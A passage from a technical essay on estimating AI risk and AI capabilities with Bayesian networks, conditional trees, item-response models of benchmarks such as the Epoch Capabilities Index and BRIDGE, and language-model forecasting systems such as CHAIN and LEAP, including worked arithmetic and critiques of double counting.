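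Pilditch drew 10,000 sets of inputs for each year and got an average of 1.68% by 2070, with a standard deviation of 1.25 percentage points. The average for 2100 was 6.53%. Enumerating the network with only the central values gives 1.6% for 2070, so the spread around those values has little effect on the average.

The network's 1.68% is about three times the 0.5% that comes from multiplying together the overall probabilities of the four necessary conditions and the average chance of catastrophe across the two incentive cases. That shortcut gives a lower number mainly because it counts the 65% for a workable design four times. The network's total is still lower than Carlsmith's 5%, largely because of the 20% for the surrounding system. Setting that 20% to 100% would give 7.9%. Pilditch calls for more research on this number, and anyone who disagrees with the 1.68% should probably examine it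 before changing the network's structure. Progress since Pilditch wrote also makes the two 65% figures look low, and setting both to 100% gives 3.7%.

Pilditch misidentifies the cause of an error in one teaching example. If a build has a 30% chance of being feasible and an 80% chance of happening if feasible, the probability of a build is 24%. Pilditch then adds a second parent, an incentive with a probability of 60%, and says that a feasible build happens 90% of the time with the incentive and 5% without it. The probability of a build falls to about 17%, and Pilditch concludes that leaving out the incentive caused the overestimate. But the new numbers imply that a feasible build happens 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 56% of the time, not 80%. Anyone who had started with 56% would have got 17% without the extra node. Adding the incentive was useful because it revealed that the 80% estimate relied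 on an unstated assumption that the incentive would be present.

### Mapping arguments and extracting them from texts

*Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022) maps the main hypotheses and disagreements about catastrophic risk from AI, building on an earlier diagram by Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah. The team drew on the literature and on talks with experts, and planned to finish a qualitative map before asking experts for probabilities, which its software can take as input. A qualitative map like this helps people find where they disagree, but it can't yield a probability until someone fills in its tables with estimates.

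Drawing such maps by hand is slow, and a follow-up project called AMTAIR aims to have language models extract them from written arguments. *Context and Theoretical Foundations*, a chapter of the thesis behind the project, describes what the software has to find in a text: the claims, which claims support others, the unstated assumptions, and the author's expressions of doubt. The software then turns these into nodes, arrows and probabilities. Carlsmith's report is the main test case because it already has numbered premises with probabilities.

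Errors get in easily even in that case. The chapter lists Carlsmith's six premises with probabilities of 80%, 95%, 40%, 65%, 50% and 65%, and gives their product as 5%. These probabilities multiply to 6.4%, and they differ from those in Carlsmith's own report, which do multiply to 5%. Automatically checking that the probabilities multiply to the stated result would catch this kind of mistake.

A harder problem is that most texts don't contain the numbers a network needs. An author may say how likely a claim is if the previous one is true, but seldom how likely it is if the previous one is false. A claim with three parents needs eight probabilities, and an essay might imply two of them. The person or program building the network has to make up the rest. The builder can also easily treat two arguments as separate when both rely on the same unstated assumption, which would bring back the double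 counting that the network is supposed to prevent.

### Conditional trees

The Forecasting Research Institute tried a simpler kind of network that people can learn in about ten minutes. In a *conditional tree*, each node is a possible event, and each link shows how much more or less likely the next event becomes if the first one happens. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) used these trees in *Conditional Trees* to find good forecasting questions about whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. They interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters (generalists with excellent records) about events that would change their minds, and turned the answers into 75 questions.

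Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was and what they would believe about extinction if it did or didn't happen. The researchers used these answers to calculate each question's *value of information*, the average change in belief that its answer would bring. A question about a shocking event therefore scores low if the event almost certainly won't happen. Nine of the 13 tree questions in the final comparison scored higher than all ten popular questions from forecasting platforms. Among questions that resolve by 2030, the tree questions were nine times as informative on average (p = 0.025).

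The superforecasters' answers suggest that even the best questions would resolve little of their uncertainty about extinction. The top question, about large-scale deaths from AI followed by an ineffective response, would resolve about 6% of it, and the best platform question 0.3%. However, there were only eight superforecasters, and they were relatively sceptical of AI risk. They also gave many of their forecasts very quickly, about events they considered improbable.

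Averages from a conditional tree need careful handling because they can conflict even when each expert's forecasts are consistent. *Context and Theoretical Foundations* reproduces a tree that gives AI systems a 37% probability of causing "administrative disempowerment" by 2030, for example by freezing the assets of many citizens. The probability of extinction is 31.6% if this happens and 14.3% if it doesn't. The total probability of extinction should therefore be 0.37 × 31.6% + 0.63 × 14.3% = 20.7%, but the expert group's average forecast was 17%. The mismatch arises because the researchers multiplied the group's average forecast by its average *relative* change, and because experts answered different sets of questions.

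It is also a mistake to multiply the effects of separate warning signs as if they were independent. In the same tree, the three signs raise the risk by factors of 1.9, 1.4 and 1.5, and applying all three to 17% gives 68%. But if one sign appears, the others are probably more likely to appear too. A full network can represent the cause they share, while a tree needs each factor to be conditional on the signs already seen.

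### Checks against outcomes

No one has yet compared these AI-risk networks with actual outcomes. Pilditch's forecast concerns 2070, and the first conditional-tree questions resolve in 2030. McCaslin and colleagues plan to check then whether forecasters change their minds as they said they would. That would test how well the forecasters predict their own beliefs, since the value of information depends on what they expect to believe, not on whether they are right about extinction.

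SaferAI's checks so far have tested for consistency. In one, the researchers secretly falsified three of 12 probabilities before sending them to an expert reviewer, who objected to all three. In another, they gave simulated experts two benchmarks that test similar abilities, and the resulting estimates differed by at most 3.6 percentage points. Murray and colleagues accept that two methods can agree and both be wrong.

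They would like to register predictions in advance for controlled studies that compare people working with and without AI. Such studies could test a single arrow, from a benchmark result to success at one step, without waiting for a disaster. Records of real attacks are harder to use because AI systems improve while attackers and defenders also change, which makes it difficult to tell which change caused what. Testing arrows separately also wouldn't show whether the network has the right shared causes. Researchers would need to measure how often several steps succeed or fail together.

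## Putting benchmarks on a common scale

Linking benchmarks pair by pair soon becomes unmanageable, because 41 benchmarks form 820 pairs and many pairs have few tested models in common. The alternative is to give every score the same parent in a Bayesian network, a *latent ability*, which is an unobserved quantity that drives performance on all the tests. Treating ability as a common cause carries the usual assumption that scores are conditionally independent given the ability.

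Educational testers developed this approach, called *item response theory*, to compare students who had taken different exams. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a joint project of the research group Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, applied a version of it to AI models:

score(m, b) = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

C_m is the ability of model m, D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b, and α_b is the benchmark's slope. A model scores 50% when its ability equals the difficulty. The slope determines how quickly scores rise around that point.

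Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. They estimated the abilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduced those scores. The data don't determine the zero or the unit of the scale. For example, adding 5 to every ability and difficulty leaves all the predictions unchanged. So they gave WinoGrande, an old common-sense test, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On that scale, GPT-4 has an estimated ability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has one of 2.65.

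The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is the version Epoch AI maintains, and AECI, the series METR used, is Anthropic's variant. The ECI uses 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. It now sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains that a Bayesian fit gives every other model a 90% interval relative to those two.

### Comparing models that never took the same test

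Suppose benchmark A has a difficulty of 0, benchmark B is newer and harder, and both have a slope of 1. An old model has a score only on A, a new model has a score only on B, and a third model has scores on both.

| Model | Score on A | Score on B | Ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 73% | | 1 |
| Linking | 88% | 27% | 2 |
| New | | 73% | 4 |

The linking model's 88% on A puts its ability at 2. Its 27% on B then puts B's difficulty at 3, so the new model's 73% on B puts the new model's ability at 4. The equation also predicts the missing scores: 12% for the old model on B and 98% for the new model on A. In practice B's slope is unknown too, and estimating it takes at least two linking models of different ability.

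The linking model is a shared source of error for every model tested only on B. If it had scored 92% on A, its estimated ability would be 2.4, and the estimates for those models would also rise by 0.4. Ho and colleagues reduced the risk of such shared errors by leaving out models with three or fewer benchmark scores. When they required less overlap, more models got implausible ability estimates.

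The method can also count the same evidence twice. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would double its weight, although the questions and answers would be the same. Similarly, a forecaster who adds three near-identical coding tests to the table counts nearly the same evidence three times.

Ability at the frontier rose by 0.55 units a year, and this trend doesn't seem to depend on a few benchmarks. When the researchers dropped random sets of benchmarks 100 times, the median was 0.54 units a year, and 95% of the results fell between 0.43 and 0.64. However, this test can't reveal an error that most of the benchmarks share.

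### A benchmark as a sensor

A benchmark can measure ability only over a limited range. Epoch AI compares two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4 on the ECI scale. ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, has a slope of 0.21, so a model needs about 13 more points of ability to raise its score from 20% to 80%. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, has a slope of 0.08, so the same improvement takes about 35 points. ARC-AGI therefore separates similar models better, but over a narrower range.

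Outside that range, a small difference in score can mean a large difference in ability. Epoch AI assumes that a benchmark's scores vary by some amount s around the prediction when the expected score μ is 50%, and by 2s√(μ(1 − μ)) in general. The variation shrinks near 0% and 100%, but the curve flattens faster. Dividing the variation by the steepness of the curve, αμ(1 − μ), gives the approximate error in ability from a single score:

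error ≈ 2s / (α√(μ(1 − μ)))

If s is 5 percentage points, the errors in ECI points are:

| Expected score | Slope 0.21 | Slope 0.08 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.0 | 2.5 |
| 80% | 1.2 | 3.1 |
| 95% | 2.2 | 5.7 |
| 99% | 4.8 | 12.6 |

A score of 99% leaves five times as much uncertainty about a model's ability as a score of 50%. The uncertainty is lopsided, since a near-perfect score rules out low ability but hardly limits how high the ability could be. Low scores have the opposite problem. Ho and colleagues suspect this led them to overestimate the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, since few models had yet done well on them.

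Mistakes in a benchmark's answer key make saturation harder to recognise. If 4% of the official answers are wrong, a flawless model will score about 96%. With a slope of 0.21, the equation would place that model only 15 points above the benchmark's difficulty, however capable it was. Epoch AI protects against this mainly by including a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%.

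### Correlated scores and correlated errors

Correlated errors reduce the effective number of benchmarks, just as they reduce the effective number of news reports. If two benchmarks each estimate a model's ability with an error of 4 points, their average has an error of 2.8 if the errors are independent and 3.5 if they have a correlation of 0.5. With ten such benchmarks, the average would have an error of 1.3 in the first case and 3.0 in the second. Epoch AI's model gives each score independent noise, so its intervals will be too narrow if benchmarks tend to err in the same direction.

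Scores themselves are strongly correlated. Epoch AI ranked models on each benchmark and found a median correlation of 0.73 between the rankings. For benchmarks in the same category, such as maths or coding, the median was 0.79, and for benchmarks in different categories it was 0.68. (Epoch AI's description of its analysis gives the two figures in the opposite order. Its conclusion that correlations are nearly as high across categories as within them fits only the order given here.)

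As in the earlier example of two evaluators, scores can be strongly correlated even when their errors aren't. The table shows how the correlation between two sets of ability estimates, each with an error of 4 points, also depends on the range of models tested.

| Spread of true abilities (standard deviation) | Errors independent | Errors correlated at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 12 points | 0.90 | 0.95 |
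| 4 points | 0.50 | 0.75 |

The correlation between two benchmarks' scores depends more on the range of models tested than on whether the benchmarks' errors are correlated. Scores correlate more strongly when the errors are independent and the range is wide than when the errors are correlated and the range is narrow. Epoch AI warns of this effect in its own figures. METR's time-horizon results run from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, and almost any test would rank models that far apart in the same order.

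To find correlated errors, an analyst has to look at the differences between actual and predicted scores. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, and worse on GeoBench, which uses images. Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. For a Claude model, two coding benchmarks would therefore probably both overestimate general ability, while the errors from a coding benchmark and an image benchmark would partly cancel out. But strength in coding is relevant to a forecast about a week-long software project, so the forecaster shouldn't want it to cancel out. Epoch AI publishes separate indices for maths, software engineering and cybersecurity, which suit such questions better.

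Individual questions share errors too. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) analysed more than 4,000 models from a public leaderboard and tried six ways of explaining their answers through underlying abilities. In all six, answers to some questions remained correlated after accounting for ability. Many of the models were also modified copies of a few originals, so they provided much less information than 4,000 independent models would have.

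One possible cause is that a benchmark's author words all the questions in a similar way. Jo and Wilson (2025), in *What Does Your Benchmark Really Measure?*, describe a score as true performance plus random error plus a bias due to wording. Adding questions in the same style reduces the random error but not the bias. Jo and Wilson tested seven small open models on eight tasks and compared the original questions with reworded versions. In 38 of the 56 comparisons, the original score was systematically too high or too low, by up to 15 percentage points.

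Contamination and deliberate optimisation can also inflate several scores at once. To check for this, Ho and colleagues compared benchmarks whose results AI companies publish with benchmarks they ignore. Estimated abilities were 0.12 units higher on the published ones, or less than three months of progress. A gap of that size could easily be chance, so the test neither shows inflation nor rules it out.

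### Converting difficulty into human working time

An ability of 2.65 doesn't correspond to any particular task. Ho and colleagues converted abilities into METR's time horizons, measured in minutes, with a fitted formula:

time horizon = exp(3.69 × C − 4.58)

The conversion from ability to time horizon gives about three hours for GPT-5 and fits METR's measurements well, with an R² (the share of variation explained) of 0.85. But each unit of ability multiplies the horizon by 40, so overestimating ability by 0.1 raises the estimated horizon by 45%.

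Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026), in *BRIDGE*, work with individual tasks instead of whole benchmarks. Their method has two steps. The first estimates an ability θ for each model, and a difficulty b and slope a for each task, from records of which models succeeded at which tasks:

P(model j completes task i) = σ(a_i × (θ_j − b_i))

The second fits a straight line between difficulty and the logarithm of h, the time a person needs:

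log(h_i) = slope × b_i + intercept

BRIDGE fits the line to 170 METR tasks with known human times. The fit has an R² of 0.81, and each additional unit of difficulty multiplies the human time by 2.26. For a task without a known human time, BRIDGE estimates the difficulty from the models' results and uses the line to convert it to a time. A model's 50% horizon is the human time that corresponds to a difficulty equal to the model's ability.

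On Cybench, a set of hacking challenges with recorded human times, 92% of BRIDGE's estimates were between half and twice the recorded time. The test left out challenges that no model had solved, for which the method can't give a reliable estimate. BRIDGE's 50% horizons doubled about every six months, and Liu and colleagues present this as independent support for METR's estimate of about seven months.

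The support is only partly independent, because all the human times used to fit the line are METR's. If METR's times were all double the true values, BRIDGE's horizons would also be too long, but the doubling time would not change. If METR overestimated the times for long tasks more than for short ones, both methods would make progress look too fast.

The two also share models. BRIDGE uses METR's results for 14 models, from GPT-2 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet of February 2025, so much of the earlier part of its trend rests on the same data. Newer models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 have no METR results in BRIDGE. BRIDGE estimates their abilities from other benchmarks, mainly SWE-bench Verified, and these results are the new evidence. But only six models have results on both METR's tasks and SWE-bench Verified. Of the 14, only GPT-4o has Cybench results, and none has results on BRIDGE's other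 two benchmarks. The position of every newer model therefore depends on a few older ones, as in the three-model example.

A doubling time of six months is also further from other estimates than it might seem. At 0.55 units a year, the formula from Ho and colleagues implies a doubling about every four months. Over three years, the horizon would grow 35-fold at METR's rate, 64-fold at BRIDGE's and about 440-fold at the rate from Ho and colleagues. Some of the difference may be real, because the estimates cover different periods and progress sped up in 2024.

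### Eighteen abilities or one

ADeLe (AI Evaluation with Demand Levels) uses 18 abilities instead of a single one, including attention, reasoning and several kinds of knowledge. The ADeLe study appeared in *Nature* on 1 April 2026, according to Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study’s model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* (2026).

Microsoft's *ADeLe* rates each task from 0 to 5 for how much it demands of each ability. A language model can assign these ratings by following written criteria. The researchers then run a model on many rated tasks, and the model's score for an ability is the level of demand at which it has a 50% chance of success. They did this for 15 models and found, for example, that one model could score above 90% on one "reasoning" benchmark and below 15% on another, because the second demanded far more.

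ADeLe, which compares a model's abilities with a new task's demands, predicted success or failure with about 88% accuracy for models such as GPT-4o. That number is hard to judge alone, since always predicting success would be 80% accurate for a model that succeeds 80% of the time. Calibration is more useful to a forecaster who needs a probability for a link in a chain of evidence. *Recent progress on the science of evaluations*, by a co-author of the ADeLe study, reports an expected calibration error of 0.022 for ADeLe on unfamiliar kinds of task, compared with 0.075 for a language model trained to make the same predictions. ADeLe was only slightly better at telling successes from failures, so its main advantage was calibration.

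The 18 abilities are fairly correlated across models, so they are not 18 independent pieces of evidence. A version with 11 broader abilities predicted about as well, but the co-author defends the finer division because it gives more detailed explanations. ADeLe doesn't yet cover the ability to plan and carry out long tasks, which a week-long software project requires.

Other researchers have estimated the number of abilities from the scores themselves, and their estimates vary with the tests used. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) finds that two dimensions are enough to approximate an 84-by-133 table of scores. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) finds that one dimension explains 47% of the variation between models on eight safety benchmarks, and three explain 77%. Strictness in refusing requests was almost unrelated to truthfulness, so a single "safety" score would hide most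 of the difference between the two. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reviews earlier studies that also disagree. One found several related abilities, and another found a general ability plus a narrower one.

Hardy and colleagues tested a compromise model in which each answer depends on one general ability and one ability specific to its benchmark. It predicted held-out answers better than a model with only a general ability, scoring 0.95 against 0.90 on a measure where 0.5 is chance. Adding correlations between the specific abilities fitted the original data more closely but lowered the score on held-out answers to 0.77, which suggests that the more flexible model had partly fitted noise.

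Comparing AI with people makes a single scale even harder to defend. Most people do very well on abstract puzzles and score near chance on postgraduate science questions, while many models do the opposite. *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) therefore uses four abilities, which predict left-out scores much better than a single ability does. But only 6% of its table has data, and repeated runs produced different sets of abilities until the researchers assumed that experts are at least as good as non-experts at everything and that new releases tend to improve on old ones. Even then, four of the ten runs placed the human groups differently, which shifted some of the forecast dates for AI overtaking those groups by years.

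### Units that depend on the curve

Which gains count as equal on these scales depends on the curve assumed to relate ability to benchmark score. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, the S-shaped curve makes a rise from 50% to 70% worth 0.85 units of ability and a rise from 70% to 90% worth 1.35. A straight line between 0% and 100% would make the two rises equal. Ho and colleagues found that such a line fitted about as well, with an R² of 0.868 against 0.864 for the curve. The data therefore give little reason to prefer one set of units to the other.

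The choice of scale matters more for claims about speed than for rankings. Epoch AI intends a 10-point gain to be equally impressive anywhere on the ECI scale, but accepts that other things people care about may not rise in proportion. If the upper part of the scale is stretched relative to the lower part, steady progress will look like acceleration. METR's finding that Anthropic's scores now rise 1.9 times as fast depends on AECI not being stretched in this way.

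Even with the right units, noise can look like acceleration. When Ho and colleagues simulated steady progress, their method wrongly detected an acceleration 38% of the time on average. METR used a different analysis, so this rate doesn't apply to its result, but the risk of false detection is a reason to want evidence besides the index.

### From tests to real work

A common scale gives a better estimate of how a model would do on more tests like those already in the table. Estimating how it would do in real work is a separate link in the chain. BRIDGE's results differ widely even between tests. For the best models of late 2025, the longest tasks they could complete 80% of the time took people about 66 minutes on MLE-bench (machine-learning competitions), 54 on METR's tasks, 44 on SWE-bench Verified and 20 on GDPval. GDPval is the closest of these to ordinary office work, since professionals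 from 44 occupations wrote its tasks. However, Liu and colleagues had another AI model grade the answers without giving it an expert's solution, which makes the GDPval result less reliable.

Suppose an index gives a 0.5 probability that a model would pass a week-long test project. The forecaster thinks that a model that passes has a 0.6 chance of handling a real project of that length, and a model that fails has a 0.1 chance. The probability that the model can handle the real project is then 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.35. If further benchmarks made it certain that the model would pass the test, this probability would rise only to 0.6. To refine the 0.6 estimate, the forecaster needs to see how models that passed such tests did on real projects.

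## Language-model forecasters that build evidence graphs

Liu and colleagues, a different team from BRIDGE's, released CHAIN in September 2026. It uses a language model to build an evidence graph from articles, then combines the chains of evidence in the graph using formulas. The formulas are meant to give less weight to old or remote evidence and to avoid treating chains that pass through the same fact as independent.

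### How CHAIN gets from articles to a probability

A small language model, GPT-4o-mini, reads the articles in pieces of a few hundred words. It lists the factual statements in each piece and the causal links between the things those statements mention. Each link has a type (causes, enables or prevents) and a strength between 0 and 1. For each question, the forecasting model then picks the *targets*, the nodes that would settle the answer.

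Suppose the question is whether, by the end of next year, a developer will release a model that can finish week-long software projects. The graph has a chain in which a new data centre leads to a larger training run, which leads to the release, the target. The link strengths are 0.8 and 0.7, and each node appears in one statement, published 100 days ago.

CHAIN first gives each statement a weight for its age t in days and its distance d from the target in links:

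age weight = t^(−d/8)

The age weight is 0.32 for the data centre, 0.56 for the training run and 1 for the release. CHAIN adds a bonus for statements that several articles repeat and caps the total at 1. The bonus is only 0.025 for a statement that appears once, so the totals are 0.34, 0.59 and 1.

Each link's weight is the average of its two nodes' values, raised to the power of their average distance divided by 4. That is 0.46^0.375 = 0.75 for the first link and 0.79^0.125 = 0.97 for the second. Multiplying strengths and weights along the chain gives its score:

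(0.8 × 0.75) × (0.7 × 0.97) = 0.41

The score would be 0.56 with one-day-old statements and 0.35 with statements nearly three years old, so age makes only a moderate difference this close to the target.

CHAIN finds chains with a breadth-first search, which explores all one-link chains, then all two-link chains, up to four links. It drops a partial chain once its score falls below 0.005. Further links can only lower a score, so this never discards a chain that would have ended above the cutoff. In a test on four datasets, the cutoff reduced the average time for search and combination from 10.5 to 2.5 seconds without changing the forecasts.

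The search starts from every node, so it also finds the one-link chain from the training run to the release, which scores 0.68. For each pair of chains on the same side of the question, CHAIN then divides the number of links they share by the number of different links they contain together, and drops the weaker chain if the result is above 0.5. These two chains share one link out of two, which gives exactly 0.5, so both stay. Noisy-OR combines their scores into 1 − 0.32 × 0.59 = 0.81.

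Chains with an odd number of "prevents" links count against whatever their target favours. Suppose there is one opposing chain, with a score of 0.3. If s is the combined score of the supporting chains and o that of the opposing chains, the graph's odds are:

odds of yes = [(1 + s) / (1 − s)] / [(1 + o) / (1 − o)]

With s = 0.81 and o = 0.3, the odds are 5.1 to 1 and the probability is 0.84. Without opposing chains, the formula gives a probability of (1 + s) / 2, the same as assuming a 50% chance of yes when every chain fails.

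Finally, CHAIN averages the graph's probability with the language model's own forecast. The graph's weight depends on the number k of remaining chains, their total score and the balance between the two sides:

balance = 0.3 + 0.7 × (chains on the smaller side / chains on the larger side)

coverage = total score × balance × ln(1 + k) / (5 × ln 11)

graph's weight = 1 / (1 + e^(−3 × (coverage − 0.3))), up to a maximum of 0.6

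The logarithm ratio and the coverage each have a maximum of 1. The three chains in the example have a total score of 1.39 and a balance of 0.65, so the coverage is 0.10 and the graph's weight is 0.36. If the language model's own forecast is 0.40, the final forecast is 0.36 × 0.84 + 0.64 × 0.40 = 0.56.

### Results on questions about AI

Liu and colleagues compared CHAIN with 13 other methods on eight datasets, using three language models and 128 test questions from each dataset. The other methods included asking the model directly, asking it to reason step by step, retrieving documents in several ways, and statistically correcting the final probabilities. One dataset, AI-Futures, covers AI companies, model releases and other industry events. Questions about these are easier to settle than questions about what a model can do.

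| Model | Brier score, asked directly | Best other method | CHAIN | Correct answers, asked directly | Correct answers, CHAIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.257 | 0.203 | 0.172 | 76 of 128 | 99 of 128 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.203 | 0.195 | 0.172 | 87 of 128 | 94 of 128 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.212 | 0.192 | 0.173 | 88 of 128 | 98 of 128 |

With DeepSeek-V3, CHAIN raised accuracy from 69% to 77%, a net gain of ten questions. The strength of this evidence depends on how often the two methods disagreed. If they gave different answers to 30 questions, CHAIN was right on 20 and wrong on 10, and a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 10% of the time. If they disagreed on only 14, the split was 12 to 2, which would occur by chance about 1% of the time.

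Calibration error is even harder to judge from 128 questions. DeepSeek-V3 had an error of 0.093 when asked directly and 0.085 with CHAIN. A perfectly calibrated forecaster whose forecasts were spread evenly between 0 and 1 would get about 0.09 by chance, because each of the ten groups would contain only about 13 questions. Without the noisy-OR component, CHAIN's error rose to 0.128, which is a larger change but still comes from one small set of questions.

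The evidence is stronger across all eight datasets. On a measure that corrects for the chance error, CHAIN averaged 0.043 and direct prompting averaged 0.156. CHAIN also had a better Brier score in all 120 comparisons with retrieval methods, although only 27 remained statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. The comparisons aren't independent, because the three models answered the same questions and used the same extracted graphs.

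All three models date from 2024 or early 2025. Liu and colleagues chose models whose training data ended before nearly all the questions resolved, so that the models couldn't just remember the answers. But it's unclear how much CHAIN would help a current model, because part of its advantage came from how badly these older models handled retrieved text. GPT-4o-mini got 59% of the AI questions right when asked directly but only 44% when it also received the ten most relevant passages.

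### How much the graph contributes

Most of the gain in accuracy probably comes from the retrieved evidence rather than the arithmetic on the chains. CHAIN gives the language model summaries and events from the graph before the model makes its own forecast. When Liu and colleagues removed noisy-OR, DeepSeek-V3 still got 97 of the 128 AI questions right, one fewer than with the full system.

They also checked whether repeated forecasting could explain the gain. Averaging five forecasts gave a Brier score of 0.231 across the eight datasets, while CHAIN got 0.199 with the same number of calls to the model. However, the five forecasts used no retrieved evidence, and CHAIN processed about five times as much text. In a fairer comparison, they gave several retrieval methods the same small collection of relevant documents for each of four datasets. Ordinary text retrieval scored 0.235 and CHAIN scored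 0.226.

The blending step can improve calibration without adding information about the question. Once the graph contains one chain, the graph's probability gets a weight of at least 0.29. A single chain with a score of 0.005 gives a graph probability of about 0.50, which would move a model's forecast from 0.05 to 0.18. Older models are often overconfident, so a pull towards 0.5 helps on average. That pull alone can't change which side of 0.5 a forecast is on, so it can't explain the higher accuracy.

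The strengths assigned to the links seem to matter very little. When Liu and colleagues shuffled them at random among the links, the average Brier score rose by only 0.0002. Replacing each strength w with 1 − w, so that the strongest links became the weakest, raised it by 0.00015. Reversing the direction of every link worsened the forecasts more, raising the score by 0.020 and cutting accuracy by 5.4 percentage points. About half of the forecasts used no chains, so the effect of shuffling on the rest may have been twice as large, but still tiny.

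One reason may be that the strengths aren't conditional probabilities. GPT-4o-mini's instructions define a strength as how directly the text supports the causal link, not as a forecast probability. An article might state plainly that a new data centre enables larger training runs, which would justify a strength near 1 even if only a third of new data centres lead to a larger run. CHAIN also treats "enables" the same as "causes" in its scores, and the graph doesn't record how likely a training run is without the data centre. If several articles contain the same link, CHAIN uses the highest strength, which also favours overestimates.

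Longer chains didn't help either. In tests on four datasets, limiting chains to two links gave a Brier score of 0.201, compared with 0.207 for the default of four. The difference is small, but it fits the theorem that each extra link weakens the support.

### Shared links and shared sources

CHAIN's overlap rule misses much of the double counting it is meant to prevent. In the worked example, the score of 0.81 came from counting a single line of reasoning twice. Both chains rely on the link from the training run to the release, which scores only 0.68. If the training run is certain to happen, the combined score should be 0.68. If the run depends on the data centre, the combined score should be 0.41.

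CHAIN would also keep both routes when they share a data centre. Each route has two links and they share one, so the overlap is one link out of three. For the earlier example, CHAIN would give 0.64, where the correct probability was 0.48. It would keep even two three-link chains with two links in common, because their overlap is exactly 0.5.

The rule compares links, not the articles they came from. Two reporters might describe the same press release differently, one writing about a "computing campus" and the other about a "Texas facility". GPT-4o-mini could turn these into separate nodes, and the resulting chains would have no links in common. When the wording is the same, the bonus for repeated statements inflates the score. If ten articles reprinted the statements about the data centre and the training run, the two-link chain's score would rise from 0.41 to 0.48.

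Liu and colleagues never tested the system with only the overlap rule removed. They say they tried thresholds of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 but give no results for them. They report that the rule cut the average number of chains per question from 30.8 to 13.3. Their mathematical argument shows that removing chains lowers a noisy-OR score, but this is true whether or not the chains are redundant.

One of the paper's examples suggests that the remaining chains were far from independent. The question was whether IBM would launch a product called "Sovereign Core" by the end of February 2026. CHAIN kept 34 supporting chains and five opposing ones, and the graph's probability was 0.99999. IBM did launch the product, but the other retrieval methods found no mention of its name, so the chains were probably about IBM's general interest in the field. If all 34 relied on one assumption with a 10% chance of being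 wrong, the probability should have been no higher than 0.9. The final forecast was a more reasonable 0.84 because it averaged the graph's probability, at its maximum weight of 0.6, with the language model's own estimate of 0.60.

*LEAP* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) directly tested the effect of removing extra evidence from the same source. Its system doesn't use a graph. A language model judges how strongly each piece of evidence supports each possible answer, without seeing the other pieces, and labels the source each piece seems to come from. The system keeps one item per source, turns the judgements into likelihoods and combines them with a starting probability by Bayes' rule.

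On a subset of their questions, Chen and colleagues found that this lowered the calibration error to 0.088, from 0.184 for a model that read all the evidence at once. Without the grouping by source, the error was 0.158 and the Brier score rose from 0.206 to 0.230, so the grouping accounted for much of the improvement in calibration. Removing the starting probability hurt calibration more, raising the error to 0.213. CHAIN's graph has no such starting probability and always begins at 0.5, so for rare events CHAIN relies on the language model's own forecast to lower the probability.

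The benchmark for LEAP mixes forecasts with questions a person could answer by browsing the web, so the results may not fully apply to forecasting. Still, the benchmark is the more relevant test for someone reading ten stories about one AI announcement.

### Forecasters that see different evidence

The AIA Forecaster, a 2025 system from AIA Labs at the investment firm Bridgewater, gathers evidence without building a graph. Language models search for material, then read it all together to make a forecast. The system averages several independent runs and extremizes the result by multiplying its log-odds by √3, which turns 0.70 into 0.81. Yuan and colleagues, who include one of its developers, tried both steps on a GPT-5.1 forecaster. Averaging helped, as described earlier, but extremizing worsened the Brier score by 1.7%.

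In *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts*, Li, Tao and colleagues (2026) tried to make three copies of GPT-5.4-mini more independent by giving them different documents. For each of 375 questions from the prediction market Polymarket, all three copies received the most relevant half of the documents, and each received a separate share of the rest. The copies made forecasts, read each other's forecasts and reasons, and revised their own. The system then averaged the results, giving more weight to forecasts further from 0.5.

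Li and colleagues argue that giving the copies separate documents makes their errors less correlated. In their simplest case, where shared and private documents contribute equally to the error, the correlation is 0.5. Three copies are then equivalent to 1.5 independent forecasters by the formula for the effective number of sources, compared with one if they all read the same documents. They acknowledge that documents about the same question often overlap, so the errors from private documents won't be fully independent.

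| Version | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Full system | 0.178 |
| All copies see every document | 0.193 |
| Equal weights in the average | 0.196 |
| No exchange between copies | 0.206 |
| Exchange of probabilities without reasons | 0.211 |

With the documents split among them and no exchange, the three copies did slightly worse than a single prompt to one model, which scored 0.201. Sharing only probabilities didn't help, but sharing reasons gave each copy some information about the documents it hadn't received.

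The benefit of splitting the documents is less certain than the table suggests. Over three runs, the full system's average score was 0.189, with a standard deviation of 0.009, so the 0.178 was a good run. The average is only slightly better than the 0.193 for copies that saw everything. With DeepSeek-V3.2, the full system averaged 0.163, compared with 0.184 without any exchange. This is evidence that sharing reasons helps, but it doesn't isolate the effect of splitting the documents.

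A version of the AIA Forecaster scored 0.247 in the same test, barely better than always answering 0.5. This score is weak evidence about the real system, because the tested version had to use a small model and a fixed set of documents instead of running its own searches.

### Making related forecasts consistent

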